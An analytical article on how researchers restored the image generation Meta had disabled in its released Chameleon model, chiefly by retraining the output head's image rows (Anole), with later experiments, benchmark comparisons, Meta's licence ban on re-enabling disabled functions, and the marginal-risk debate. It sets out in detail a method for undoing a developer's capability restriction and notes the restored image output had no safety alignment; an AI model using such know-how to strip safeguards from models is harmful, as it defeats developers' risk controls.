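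The researchers' claim that Anole can produce its illustrated egg recipe "in just a few seconds" is also doubtful. Each picture consists of 1,024 tokens generated in sequence, so producing even one in that time would require several hundred tokens per second, far more than the Meta researchers measured.

Outsiders later judged Anole's interleaved answers less favorably. *Interleaved Scene Graphs for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation Assessment* (2024) tested Anole alongside other models that generate both text and images, and found significant deficiencies in how all of them followed instructions to combine the two. GAIR had shown that image output worked again, and anyone could verify this by running the published weights, but the examples GAIR printed are much weaker evidence of how well it worked.

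### Text and image understanding after the retraining

GAIR's other main claim is that Anole kept Chameleon's text abilities and image understanding. GAIR presents this as an aim in the paper and as a result in the later post. Neither reports a test comparing the two models' answers to the same questions.

Much of the claim follows from the method, however. When the two models read the same input, the frozen layers compute the same final vector, and the frozen text rows turn it into the same text logits. The ratio between the probabilities of any two text tokens depends only on the difference between their logits:

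$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$$

Retraining the image rows can't change this ratio. It can only change how much probability goes to image tokens, and software that masks those tokens removes that difference. Anole and Chameleon should therefore behave identically when producing only text. This also applies to answering questions about a photograph, because the image encoder, the embedding table and the layers that read the photograph are unchanged.

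The guarantee is weaker when image output is switched on. Whether the model continues the text or starts an image then depends on the score of the marker that opens an image. GAIR may have retrained the row for this marker, in which case Anole could start images more or less often than Meta's internal model did. Each image also influences the text that follows it, so a flawed image could lead to worse text. A test of interleaved answers would therefore have been useful, even though a test of ordinary text answers would have revealed little.

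*Zebra-CoT* (2025), which introduced a dataset for reasoning with text and images, reports that Anole scored between 8.5 and about 26.5 percent on seven benchmarks of visual reasoning. These scores don't measure what GAIR's retraining changed, because the study compares Anole with a further-trained version of Anole. Given the frozen layers, the low scores most likely reflect the limits of Chameleon-7B.

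### Disclaimers

The paper ends with a short section on limitations. In it, Chern and colleagues say that Anole is for research use only, that its weights carry the same license as Chameleon, and that the training images remain under LAION's license. They don't mention that Chameleon's license forbids enabling functions Meta disabled.

The Anole paper says its developers "have not aligned the image generation capabilities" to make them safe and harmless. It asks users to be cautious and to report concerning behavior. It describes no filter on prompts or generated images, and no test of how Anole responds to requests for harmful images.

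Some of Meta's safety tuning probably survived, because it had changed the layers and the text rows, which GAIR left alone. When Anole is free to answer in text, it should often refuse the requests that Chameleon would have refused in writing. But in image mode the software allows only image tokens, so once a picture has begun, the model can't write a refusal until all 1,024 of them are finished.

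## What the retraining recovered: experiments after Anole

The Anole paper showed that Chameleon could generate images again, but its few printed examples couldn't show how much of the original ability had come back. GAIR researchers Zhulin Hu, Yan Ma, Jiadi Su, Ethan Chern and Pengfei Liu reported further experiments in a post for ICLR's 2025 blog track. They varied the training images and the model size, then tried training all of the model's parameters instead of only the image rows.

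### Four pictures of faces

In one of these experiments, researchers trained the output head of the released Chameleon on only four pictures of faces until the loss stopped falling. The resulting model also drew camels, dogs, wine glasses and valleys, none of which appeared in those pictures.

Four pictures come to 4,096 image tokens, or less than 7 kilobytes, about as much as two pages of plain text. That is too little data to have taught the model what a camel looks like, and the image decoder doesn't receive the prompt, so the knowledge must come from the frozen transformer layers. GAIR also concludes that these layers learned to generate images in pretraining, and that training the output head only brings out that ability.

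Training on faces can help the model generate camels because an image token stands for a small patch, not an object. The token for a smooth, light brown patch could appear in both a cheek and a sand dune. If the layers produce similar final vectors in both places, the row trained to match the vector for the cheek will also work for the dune.

However, this can't be the whole explanation. Four pictures contain at most 4,096 different codes, so at least half of the 8,192 image codes were never the correct answer during training. For those codes, training could only push their rows away from the vectors that came up.

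Suppose that in the five-token example from the earlier sections, image token B never occurs in the training pictures. After the training step on A, the row for B is about $(-0.48, 0.04)$ and the row for A is about $(1.24, 1.48)$. At a position where the final vector is $(3, 0)$ and B is the correct token, with the text tokens masked, Meta's original rows would give B a probability of 95 percent. The retrained rows give it less than 1 percent, so the model picks A.

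The four-face model could have drawn camels despite this problem in two ways. Half the codebook or less may be enough for a recognizable picture, especially if many codes stand for similar patches. Or, if Meta only added noise to the trained rows, each row would still partly align with the right vectors, and training on the four faces would only have had to correct a distortion.

If the old rows partly survived, Meta could have made the four-face shortcut much less effective by overwriting them completely. GAIR could have tested this by filling the image rows with random numbers and training on the same four faces, but the post reports no such run. Overwriting the rows would probably not have stopped Anole, since its nearly 6,000 pictures gave each code hundreds of examples on average.

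The post doesn't report how many prompts the researchers tried on the four-face model or give a benchmark score. The result is strong evidence that the frozen layers could still generate images, but weaker evidence that Meta had damaged only the output head. If Meta's safety tuning had also made the layers somewhat worse at generating images, the model could still have produced a camel. Detecting a partial loss would require comparing the model with the version Meta kept.

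### More pictures and a larger model

If the layers already hold the ability to generate images and the retrained rows only bring it out, adding training images should soon stop helping. GAIR increased the training set from about 6,000 to 30,000 high-quality images and saw no noticeable improvement. The generated images looked attractive but often didn't follow the prompt. For example, when the researchers asked for a city at night with sidewalks and pedestrians, the model left out the pedestrians.

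They then added 100,000 images from JourneyDB, a collection of pictures made with the commercial image generator Midjourney. Faces became more accurate and waterfalls better shaped, but a prompt that called for someone holding a guitar still failed. The model didn't improve noticeably even on prompts from its JourneyDB training data. It drew animals and some other subjects well but remained weak on others, including some that the new pictures covered.

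This pattern fits the method, because a row can only score information that is already in the final vector $h$. If the layers don't represent the guitar in the person's hands, changing the rows can't add it. By 30,000 pictures, the rows had probably come close to the best fit that these fixed vectors allow. But GAIR judged this series by eye, so it could have missed a small gain.

Too little training caused a different fault in some models, a horizontal break across the picture. One image of Times Square had a dividing line across the middle, with a dinosaur above it and another of similar color below. The researchers suspect the order of generation is the cause. Chameleon produces image tokens row by row from the top left, so a model with poorly trained output rows may lose the context of the upper half and start the scene again.

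GAIR also applied its recipe to the larger Chameleon. With identical prompts, the larger model included details that the 7B model missed, such as a sunset and rising smoke. It scored about 10 percent higher on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images match their prompts. The post gives neither score, so the 10 percent could be a relative gain or ten percentage points.

The researchers suggest that the improvement may reflect a scaling law, a predictable gain in quality with model size, but two models are too few to establish one. The experiment does show that the same method also restored image generation in Meta's larger Chameleon model.

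### Training all the parameters

GAIR then trained the whole model to get past the limits of the output head. Its researchers had already tried this with Anole's original setup and the same pictures, but the model produced only stripes.

The post doesn't explain the stripes, but the noisy output rows are a likely cause. When training also updates the layers, it pushes the final vector in a direction that depends on those rows:

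$$h \leftarrow h + \eta \sum_i (a_i - p_i)\,w_i$$

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for training the rows. Training moves $h$ this way indirectly, by changing the parameters that produce it.

In the five-token example, $h$ is $(1, 2)$, and the large second component encodes that A comes next. With Meta's original rows and $\eta = 1$, one step raises that component from 2 to about 2.3. With the noisy rows, the same step lowers it to about 1.4, so the layers adapt to the noise and start to lose information. Freezing the layers while the rows recover prevents this, which may be why the smaller intervention worked better.

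GAIR's later experiments therefore started from Anole, whose rows already worked. After the researchers trained all of Anole's parameters on text alone, the model could handle only text. When they mixed text answers with text-to-image examples, it kept those two skills and could still describe pictures, but it no longer produced answers that alternate text and images. They also tried the penalty on the softmax denominator that Meta had used to stabilize Chameleon's training. With 10,000 examples, half text and half text-to-image, it did not noticeably improve image quality.

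### Low loss, chaotic pictures

Training all the parameters on text-to-image data reduced the loss from about 5 to 0.005, but the generated pictures became completely chaotic.

Since the loss is $-\log p$, a value of 5 means that the model typically gave the correct next image token a probability of about 0.7 percent. That is much better than random guessing among 8,192 codes, which would give a loss of about 9, and the probability is low partly because many different codes could plausibly continue a patch of grass or sky. A loss of 0.005 corresponds to a probability of 99.5 percent. No model could predict the patches of an unfamiliar photograph with such certainty, so this one had almost certainly memorized its training pictures.

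Memorization does little to help the model generate new pictures, because during training it always receives the real preceding tokens, while during generation it continues from its own. With an unfamiliar prompt, it has no memorized sequence to follow, so it makes overconfident choices, and each bad choice becomes part of the input for the rest of the 1,024 tokens.

Overconfidence also removes variety that image generation needs, because a model that puts 99.5 percent of the probability on one token behaves much like one that always takes the most probable token. *Accelerating Auto-regressive Text-to-Image Generation with Training-free Speculative Jacobi Decoding* (2024) compared ways of choosing tokens for the prompt "a cat on a mat." Always taking the most probable token gave poor, uniform images, and drawing at random from a larger set of candidates gave more detail.

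GAIR's researchers suggest instead that training can get stuck in local minima, which are common because cross-entropy scores only one token at a time. This is hard to reconcile with their reported loss of 0.005, which is already close to the minimum of zero. Training did lower the loss, but a low loss was a poor guide to image quality. The post doesn't report the loss on images outside the training set, which would show whether the model had memorized the training images.

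### The reconstruction loss

To fix the chaotic pictures, GAIR added a second training goal, the reconstruction loss. Chern, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Generated Images*, give the details. An extra linear layer turns the final vector for each patch into a predicted codebook vector $\mathbf{p}$, and the program compares it with the actual codebook vector $\mathbf{c}$ from the training picture. For one picture and codebook vectors of length $D'$, the loss is

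$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{1024\,D'}\sum_{t=1}^{1024}\lVert \mathbf{p}_t - \mathbf{c}_t\rVert^2$$

The program adds this to the cross-entropy loss, multiplied by a weight that the researchers choose.

Cross-entropy doesn't account for how similar two codes are. Suppose the correct code has the vector $(1, 0)$ and the model favors a wrong one. The cross-entropy penalty is the same whether the wrong code's vector is $(0.9, 0.1)$, which would look almost the same, or $(-1, 0)$, which would look different. The squared distances are 0.02 and 4, so the reconstruction loss penalizes the second mistake much more.

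The researchers say the added loss lets the model optimize the picture as a whole. The published formula doesn't quite support this, because it adds up separate errors for 1,024 patches, as cross-entropy does. The benefit more likely comes from giving partial credit for near misses, which keeps the layers tied to the content of the picture.

GAIR first tested the loss on 2,000 images, a set small enough to make memorization likely. At a weight of 0.5, the model no longer collapsed into chaotic output and its pictures became more varied. At higher weights, the pictures became too smooth and lost detail. Squared error typically has this effect because predicting the average of several plausible patches minimizes the expected error, but the average looks blurred.

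The 2025 paper used GenEval to measure the effect of adding a reconstruction loss. Chern and colleagues trained Anole further on 50,000 JourneyDB images, without the guidance technique that normally strengthens the effect of the prompt. Cross-entropy alone scored 0.30. Adding the reconstruction loss gave 0.32 at a weight of 0.5, 0.33 at a weight of 1 and 0.31 at a weight of 5. The differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

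GAIR's 7B model eventually scored "over 0.39" on GenEval after training all its parameters, according to the post on ICLR Blogposts. The post doesn't give the data, loss weight or guidance settings behind this figure. A gain of about three points from the reconstruction loss wouldn't explain a rise from 0.30 to 0.39, so the other settings probably mattered more.

### GAIR's score and Meta's

GAIR calls its result comparable to the unreleased Chameleon-7B. Meta reports a GenEval score of 0.39 for Chameleon-7B in a comparison table in *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a later Meta design that combines next-token prediction for text with diffusion for images. GAIR's figure is therefore correct.

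The table cites the original Chameleon paper for this model, but the Georgia Tech slides list no image-generation benchmark from that paper, so Meta's researchers probably ran the test themselves on the internal version. Later tables, including the one in *Lumina-DiMOO* (2025), repeat the 0.39 without scores for the separate categories. These later figures don't look like independent measurements, which outsiders couldn't have made without Meta's weights.

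GenEval uses six kinds of prompt: a single object, two objects, a number of objects, a color, a spatial position, and colors assigned to particular objects. Software detects the objects in each generated image and checks them against the prompt. The overall score is the average of the six categories, so a middling score can include large differences between categories. In the run by Chern and colleagues that scored 0.30, the model got 84 percent of the single-object prompts right but only 2 percent of the position prompts.

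The same paper reports higher scores for a version of Anole that learned to criticize its first picture and draw a second. Its developers trained it on about 4 million JourneyDB pairs and then on 40,000 examples of pictures with critiques. The table sets these results beside the others:

| Model | Further training | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B inside Meta | None by outsiders | 0.39 |
| Anole, without guidance | 50,000 images | 0.30 |
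| Anole, without guidance, with reconstruction loss | 50,000 images | 0.33 |
| GAIR's 7B model in the blog post | All parameters, data not stated | Over 0.39 |
| Self-critique model, first picture | About 4 million pairs and 40,000 critiques | 0.45 |
| Self-critique model, second picture | Same | 0.48 |

GAIR's model matched Meta's overall score, but this doesn't prove that retraining the output head recovered everything Meta had withheld. The researchers had also trained the layers on new images, which could have added abilities or repaired damage. GAIR published no overall GenEval score for the original Anole, which would have tested the output-head method by itself.

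The closest comparison uses FID, where lower is better. Zhou and colleagues give the internal Chameleon-7B an FID of 26.74 on MS-COCO captions. *Accelerating Auto-regressive Text-to-Image Generation with Training-free Speculative Jacobi Decoding*, which uses Anole to test a faster way of generating images, reports 28.87 for Anole at its normal speed. The two teams used different sets of captions. Zhou and colleagues' standard test has 30,000 captions, while the other team used the 5,000 pictures in the MS-COCO 2017 validation set. FID tends to be higher with fewer images, so the difference in tests may explain some or all of the gap. Subject to that uncertainty, the scores suggest that retraining half a percent of the parameters recovered most of the image quality that FID measures.

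The Transfusion paper reports a third FID score, 29.6, that is easy to confuse with these. It is for a new 7B model that Zhou and colleagues trained with Chameleon's method on 0.5 trillion tokens, to compare the two designs under equal conditions. This research baseline had a lower resolution than the model Meta had kept back, which had trained on 6 trillion text tokens and 3.5 billion images.

Neither version of Chameleon was a strong image generator. In Zhou and colleagues' table, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a GenEval score of 0.43, SDXL 0.55 and Stable Diffusion 3 0.68. The first two models were already available to download when Meta released Chameleon. By October 2025, *Lumina-DiMOO* listed Janus-Pro, another 7B model that generates image tokens in sequence, at 0.80. In a small set of human ratings, *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) found Anole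 significantly worse than most of the models it compared. The paper attributes this mainly to image editing, which GAIR hadn't trained Anole to do.

GenEval's automatic scorer also makes mistakes. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) cites a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in which people judged 96.7 percent of the images correct and the scorer 82.1 percent. The scorer can mark correct images as wrong, and it may do so more often for some models than for others. Two models that both score 0.39 therefore passed its checks about equally often, but they could still differ in the detail and style of their images or in the kinds of prompt they handle well.

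### The Align-Anything models

The other project that restored Chameleon's image output, the PKU-Alignment group's Align-Anything, also retrained the output head of Chameleon-7B. The commit history of PKU-Alignment's *AA-chameleon-7b-base* (2024) dates the upload to September 12 and 13, 2024, about two months after Anole. GAIR had already published its method, code and data by then, so Align-Anything confirmed that the restoration could be repeated but wasn't an independent discovery of the method.

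The summary on the project's page lists 4,600 training images, but the section on performance refers to "the full data" from the LAION art collection. The smaller figure is more plausible because it is more specific and closer to GAIR's recipe, but the page doesn't resolve the conflict. If the team used the whole collection, its result is weak evidence of how small a dataset can be. GAIR's four-face experiment is better evidence that a very small dataset can work.

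The team then trained the base model on examples with text and images in both the question and the answer. It made three passes through the data and called the result AA-Chameleon-7B-Plus. The model card, PKU-Alignment's *Align-Anything Chameleon 7B Plus*, says the aim was to "further unlock" image generation and bring the answers closer to human preferences.

The researchers gave the Plus model and Anole 500 tasks that mixed text and images, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. The Plus model won 240 comparisons, lost 175 and tied 85, so it won 57.8 percent of the comparisons with a winner and 48 percent of all 500. If the two models were equally good, a gap this wide would arise by chance only once or twice in a thousand such tests.

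The comparison tests the additional training more than the restoration, because the page doesn't compare Anole with the base model. Its examples suggest one reason the extra training helped. The base model returned no picture for two of the three requests, including one to add a vintage filter to a photograph of a bathroom, while the Plus model returned a picture for all three. Retraining the output head had made image output possible, but the model still often answered image requests in text alone. A judge who preferred answers with the requested picture would favor the Plus model even if its pictures were no better than Anole's. The page doesn't report separate scores for text and images, or any human ratings to compare with GPT-4o's.

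## Later models built on Chameleon and Meta's response

GAIR and the PKU-Alignment group mainly wanted to restore Chameleon's image output. Other researchers used Meta's release as a cheap starting point for building better image generators than the one Meta had withheld.

### Lumina-mGPT: training the layers as well

In August 2024, Liu, Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Lumina-mGPT*, in which they trained both sizes of Chameleon to produce photorealistic pictures in many shapes and sizes. They thought Chameleon's image generation lagged behind the best diffusion models in quality and choice of picture sizes, so restoring it would not have been enough.

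They used about 10 million image-text pairs and trained in three stages, on pictures with an area of about 512 × 512, then 768 × 768, then 1024 × 1024 pixels. Chameleon uses one token for each 16 × 16 pixel patch, so these sizes take up 1,024, 2,304 and 4,096 tokens. The short sequences in the first stage let the model train on many pictures quickly and learn composition and a wide range of subjects. The last stage is slow but needs less data, because it mostly adds fine detail.

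Variable image shapes create a problem that Chameleon didn't have. Images of 512 × 512, 256 × 1024 and 1024 × 256 pixels all become 1,024 tokens, so the shape can't be determined from the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues added height and width tokens after the marker that opens an image, and an end-of-line token after each row of patches. The model predicts the height and width before it generates the rest of the image.

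The researchers found that, while generating an image, the model attended especially to two kinds of earlier tokens, the opening marker and the end-of-line tokens. They suggest that the opening marker carries much of the prompt's meaning into the image. Their evidence is weaker than the evidence in *The Narrow Gate* about the end-of-image token, because they only measured attention and didn't block it.

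Training the layers put Chameleon's other skills at risk because the same layers handle text. To preserve those skills, the team mixed in text conversations and examples of describing pictures. They also adopted Meta's penalty on the softmax denominator, because without it the logits grew sharply and the loss diverged. GAIR had seen no gain from the penalty, but a long run gives the logits more time to drift.

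The program left out the prompt for one example in ten, which taught the model to predict pictures without a prompt, as the guidance formula requires.

The method differs from GAIR's in scale as well as in the parameters it changes:

| | Anole | Lumina-mGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers trained | Image rows of the output head | The layers and the output head |
| Training images | 5,859 | About 10 million |
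| A100 processor-hours, 7B model | 4 | About 5,400 |
| Largest picture, in pixels | 512 × 512 | About 1024 × 1024 in area |

The team reported using 32 processors for seven days, or about 5,400 processor-hours. That is over a thousand times Anole's computing time, but about 0.6 percent of the 850,000 hours that Meta's 7B model may have taken to pretrain.

GAIR had tried training all of the released model's parameters and got only stripes, probably because the layers adapted to the noise in the output head. Liu and colleagues say they used Chameleon's pretrained models directly and describe no separate repair of the image rows, yet their training worked. The most likely reason is the amount of data. Ten million pictures amount to at least 10 billion image tokens, and GAIR's rows had recovered after a few million tokens. If the rows in Lumina-mGPT recovered at a similar speed, the noise would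 have affected the layers for only a tiny part of the run, and the rest of the training could undo the damage. A team with this much data and computing power probably didn't need to know how Meta had disabled image output.

### How good Lumina-mGPT became

Lumina-mGPT scored 0.56 on GenEval, against 0.39 for the version of Chameleon that Meta had kept to itself. Liu and colleagues list SDXL, a popular diffusion model, at 0.55, the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3 at 0.62 and DALL-E 3 at 0.67. The lead over SDXL is too small to mean much, because testing alone can change scores by a few hundredths. Their table gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 a score of 0.40, while Meta's Transfusion paper gives the same model 0.43. Lumina-mGPT was poor at drawing the right number of objects, scoring 0.27 in that category against 0.44 for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

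The comparison with Lumina-Next, a diffusion model, is more informative because both models learned from the same images and captions. Lumina-Next scored 0.46. Chameleon's pretraining on billions of images probably explains part of the 0.10 gap, although the two models also differ in design.

The additional training also raised the model's scores on tests of image understanding. On MMBench, the score rose from 19.8 for Chameleon to 32.2. On POPE, which asks whether particular objects appear in a picture, it rose from 19.4 to 70.4. POPE's questions are yes-or-no, so 19.4 is worse than guessing. Chameleon may often have refused to answer or answered in a form the test didn't accept, in which case part of the gain came from giving usable answers rather than from understanding images better.

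Liu and colleagues then trained the model on tasks whose answer is another picture, such as editing a photograph, estimating the distance to each part of a scene, and drawing one object from 16 angles. Any such task fits Chameleon's format because the program only has to turn the answer into image tokens.

### X-Prompt: pictures as instructions

Sun, Chu and colleagues used Chameleon in *X-Prompt*, a paper for the 2025 ICCV computer-vision conference. They wanted users to be able to show the model a before-and-after pair, such as a rainy photograph and the same photograph without rain, and have it make the same change to a new picture. This would help with changes that are hard to describe in words, such as imitating a little-known artist's style.

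Such a request involves at least four pictures: the example pair, the new input and the result. In Chameleon's format they take up over 4,000 tokens, so training requires a lot of computation. X-Prompt compresses the example into 32 learned tokens. While the model produces the result, a mask stops it from attending to the original example, so any information it needs from the example has to pass through those 32 tokens. Training therefore pushes the model to store the change shown in the example in those tokens.

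The team collected about 5 million training pairs and expanded them to about 8 million by reversing tasks, so that removing rain also became adding rain, and by having the model describe in text how two pictures differed. Another model, Qwen2-VL, wrote the reference descriptions. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 1,024 examples each on 128 A100 processors, or roughly two and a half passes through the data.

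X-Prompt scored 0.57 on GenEval, about the same as Lumina-mGPT. A version trained without the text-prediction tasks scored 0.49. Those tasks, which taught the model to describe pictures in words, raised the score for spatial position from 0.14 to 0.26 and the score for giving each object its own color from 0.15 to 0.28. This is some evidence that Chameleon's layers use shared computations to read and generate pictures. If so, training image generation out of those layers could also damage image understanding.

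X-Prompt also inherited an image tokenizer that loses detail. Sun and colleagues found that this loss limited results on tasks such as sharpening blurred photographs, where the output has to match the original closely. Training the transformer's layers cannot remove this limit. A team would need a better tokenizer and would then have to train the transformer on its new codes.

### GAIR's work on reasoning with generated images

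GAIR built its own 2025 project, *Thinking with Generated Images*, on Anole. The idea is that a model should be able to draw intermediate pictures while it works on a problem, as an architect sketches. Chern and colleagues chose Anole partly because it was trained on documents that alternate text and images and because it uses 1,024 tokens per picture, which kept the computation for several pictures manageable.

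Besides the self-critique model, whose scores appear in the previous section, they trained a model that splits a complex prompt into parts. When asked for two objects, it first draws each one separately, then draws a picture that combines them. It scored 0.57 on GenEval's two-object prompts, compared with 0.38 for Anole after further training on JourneyDB images.

Much of the improvement could come from better training pictures rather than the intermediate pictures. GAIR's self-critique model scored 0.51 on the same two-object prompts with its first picture, before it wrote any critique. Both new models trained on examples that GAIR made with FLUX, a strong diffusion model, while the baseline that scored 0.38 did not. A fairer test would be to train Anole on the final pictures alone, without the intermediate steps.

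The method is also slow. An answer with three pictures requires more than 3,000 image tokens, and at each step the software compares the model's predictions under five conditions so that the output still follows the original request despite the long text.

The table compares these models on GenEval, including the categories that all of them find difficult:

| Model | Two objects | Position | Colors of particular objects | Overall |
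|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B inside Meta | – | – | – | 0.39 |
| Anole, further trained | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
| GAIR's model with intermediate pictures | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.16 | – |
| Lumina-mGPT | 0.77 | – | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| X-Prompt | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| SDXL, for comparison | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

Lumina-mGPT and X-Prompt both scored far above the model Meta had withheld. Lumina-mGPT could also generate images with four times the area.

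### From starting point to comparison

Researchers were still using Anole in 2026, in some cases as a baseline for newer designs. *UniCanvas* (2026), a paper on a diffusion-based model that writes text inside the images it generates, compares its model with Anole-7B, among others. The researchers fine-tuned Anole with GAIR's published code on the same data as their own model and searched for the best settings over ten runs. One task was to look at a robot arm, write down its next action and then draw the scene after that action.

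*Self-correction Optimization for Interleaved Multimodal Generation*, published in October 2026, discusses Chameleon and Anole as earlier work. It credits Anole with making interleaved generation more accessible but does not explain there why the ability had been inaccessible. It also describes a general fault of such models, in which small early mistakes build up over a series of pictures until the subject no longer looks the same.

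### The missing support in Hugging Face Transformers

Pull request 32013, a proposed code change to Hugging Face's Transformers library, would have added support for Chameleon's image output. Most people who run open models use standard software, so this would have made image output much easier to use. The pull request appears to be the work of the Hugging Face user leloy, who converted Anole to the library's format and added a mode for producing text and images in a structured order.

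The library's version of Chameleon still lacked the image decoder. According to Align-Anything's instructions, the way the library handled images also made training harder. When a user supplies a picture, the library inserts 1,024 identical placeholders and replaces them with the real image tokens only once the model is running. This is enough for reading pictures, but to learn to generate them, the model needs the real tokens as the correct answers in the loss. Align-Anything's developers therefore converted all their pictures to tokens beforehand and copied the tokens into the training targets.

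The change apparently never reached the official library. In September 2025, more than a year after Anole, Hugging Face's documentation still described image generation as unreleased. A May 2026 copy of Align-Anything's instructions still directed users to a modified version of the library. It isn't clear whether Meta's license played any part or whether the work simply stalled.

Users could work around the lack of standard support by installing the modified software. This takes more effort than loading a supported model, and modified copies can fall behind as the official library changes. The lack of support may have kept casual users from using the restored image output, but it had little effect on research groups, which could use GAIR's code or write their own.

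### What Meta did afterward

Two years after the release, Meta still hadn't added an image-generating version to its Chameleon collection on Hugging Face. A June 2026 copy of Meta's page for the 7B model shows that the collection contained the same two models and had last changed on July 9, 2024. The conditions for access were the same, and the page still listed more details and usage examples as "coming soon."

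Meta also kept its ban on restoring image output. In August 2026, its Chameleon use policy still prohibited any action to enable functionality that Meta had disabled. Anole and Lumina-mGPT probably fell under that ban from the day their developers published them, since each gave the public a version of Chameleon that could generate images.

Some restored models nevertheless stayed available. leloy's conversion of Anole, which reuses the model card by Chern and colleagues, was still online in August 2026. Hugging Face counted 2,026 downloads of it in the preceding month. Align-Anything's instructions from May 2026 still used the public name of PKU-Alignment's restored base model to load it. The *UniCanvas* team also worked with Anole's weights that year.

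Meta has therefore not had every restored model removed, even from the site where it publishes its own. The groups involved signed their papers and would have been easy to contact, so Meta most likely chose not to enforce the clause. It could still have objected privately, or decided that weak image generators for research weren't worth a dispute. By 2025 better ones were freely available, so Meta had little to gain from pursuing Anole.

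The download figures give only a rough idea of how widely people used restored models. Meta's original 7B model had 250,049 downloads in a month, over a hundred times as many as leloy's conversion. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so automated systems can inflate both figures, and neither includes copies downloaded from other pages. The site listed only two fine-tuned versions of Meta's model, fewer than researchers had published. Such lists depend largely on uploaders naming the model they started from, so Meta couldn't rely on them to find every restored version.

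### The clause on disabled functions in later Meta models

The ban doesn't appear in Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, a text model from April 2024, but it does appear in Chameleon's terms two months later. Meta used similar wording in its *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

| Model | Release | Ban on enabling disabled functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Not in the use policy |
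| Chameleon | June 2024 | In the license and the use policy |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | In the use policy |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | In the use policy |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Not in its license, Apache 2.0 |

Meta's Llama 3.2 license requires users to follow the use policy. The clause can't have been a reaction to Anole, because Meta had written it into Chameleon's terms before GAIR began its work. Meta more likely reused existing wording.

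The Llama versions differ from Chameleon's by one word. They prohibit actions "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions," and, after a comma, actions to enable disabled functions. Read strictly, "intentionally" applies only to the first prohibition. The difference matters little in practice, because an action "to enable" something already implies a purpose. Either version would cover GAIR's work, and someone who restored a disabled function by accident would have a defense under both.

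The Llama 4 policy doesn't identify any function that Meta disabled, so users can't tell what the clause protects. Chameleon's users at least had Meta's announcement that it was withholding image generation. A more specific restriction in the Llama 4 policy denies the license's rights to its multimodal models to individuals living in the European Union and companies based there. The restriction exempts people who only use a product containing one of the models, and it doesn't involve any change to the weights.

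Meta took a different approach with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) both list the license as Apache 2.0. This standard open-source license allows anyone to modify and redistribute a work, including commercially, and does not ban enabling disabled functions. Unless Meta attached separate terms, a developer who found a dormant ability in Muse Glimmer could restore it and publish the result without breaking the license.

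## Whether withholding image output lowered the risk

GAIR restored Chameleon's image output within three weeks, and Lumina-mGPT later surpassed the version Meta had withheld. A short-lived block can still prevent harm, but any block prevents little if people have other tools for the same purpose. Whether Meta's decision made anyone safer depends on what people could already do with image generators in June 2024 and on what the restored models added.

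### Marginal risk

Researchers call this added harm marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which open models increase the harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. The paper appeared in February, four months before Chameleon's release. One of its 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta, but the paper states that the authors' views aren't necessarily those of their employers, so it isn't evidence of how Meta reached its decision.

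Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people likely to carry it out, estimates how much of the harm already happens without open models, and lists the existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make things worse. An open language model may explain how a pathogen spreads, for example, but that adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. The last two steps are to consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk and to state the assumptions behind the answer. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

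The main objection to this test is that small increases in risk add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the problem to a frog in slowly heating water, because each release looks acceptable next to the one before while the total risk keeps rising. Eighteen releases that each raise the total by 4 percent would roughly double it. The report proposes fixing a tolerable level of risk in advance and measuring every release against that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that the effect of a release is hard to estimate because it depends on what people do with the model afterward.

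Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or consider what is lost by not releasing a model, so it can't settle on its own whether a developer should release one. It is still the natural test for Meta's decision to withhold image output, because models with similar abilities were already free to download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the net added risk as minimal when an open model only copies abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. It also notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. Meta published no such comparison for Chameleon.

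### The image generators people already had

In June 2024, anyone could download the text-to-image diffusion models Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and PixArt-α. The table compares them with Meta's internal version of Chameleon-7B and with two models that followed within months. Higher GenEval scores and lower FID scores are better.

| Model | Released | GenEval | FID on MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Before Chameleon | 0.43 | 9.62 |
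| SDXL | Before Chameleon | 0.55 | – |
| PixArt-α | Before Chameleon | – | 7.32 |
| Chameleon-7B inside Meta | Withheld | 0.39 | 26.74 |
| Show-o | After Chameleon | 0.53 | 9.24 |
| Janus | October 2024 | 0.61 | 8.53 |

Chameleon's scores and the GenEval score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 come from Meta's Transfusion paper. The other figures come from *Janus* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Teams compute FID slightly differently, but that can't explain an almost threefold gap. The older models were also easier to run. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 0.9 billion parameters, while Chameleon's smaller version has 7 billion and took about 160 seconds per picture on a data-center processor in Meta's tests.

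Chameleon's one distinctive ability was mixing text and pictures in a single answer, and other open models could soon generate both with one network. Emu3, which like Chameleon turns every kind of input into discrete tokens, was out by October 2024. That month Wu and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and its university partners published Janus, which has one transformer but separate encoders for reading and generating pictures. They thought Chameleon's single encoder forced a compromise between the two tasks.

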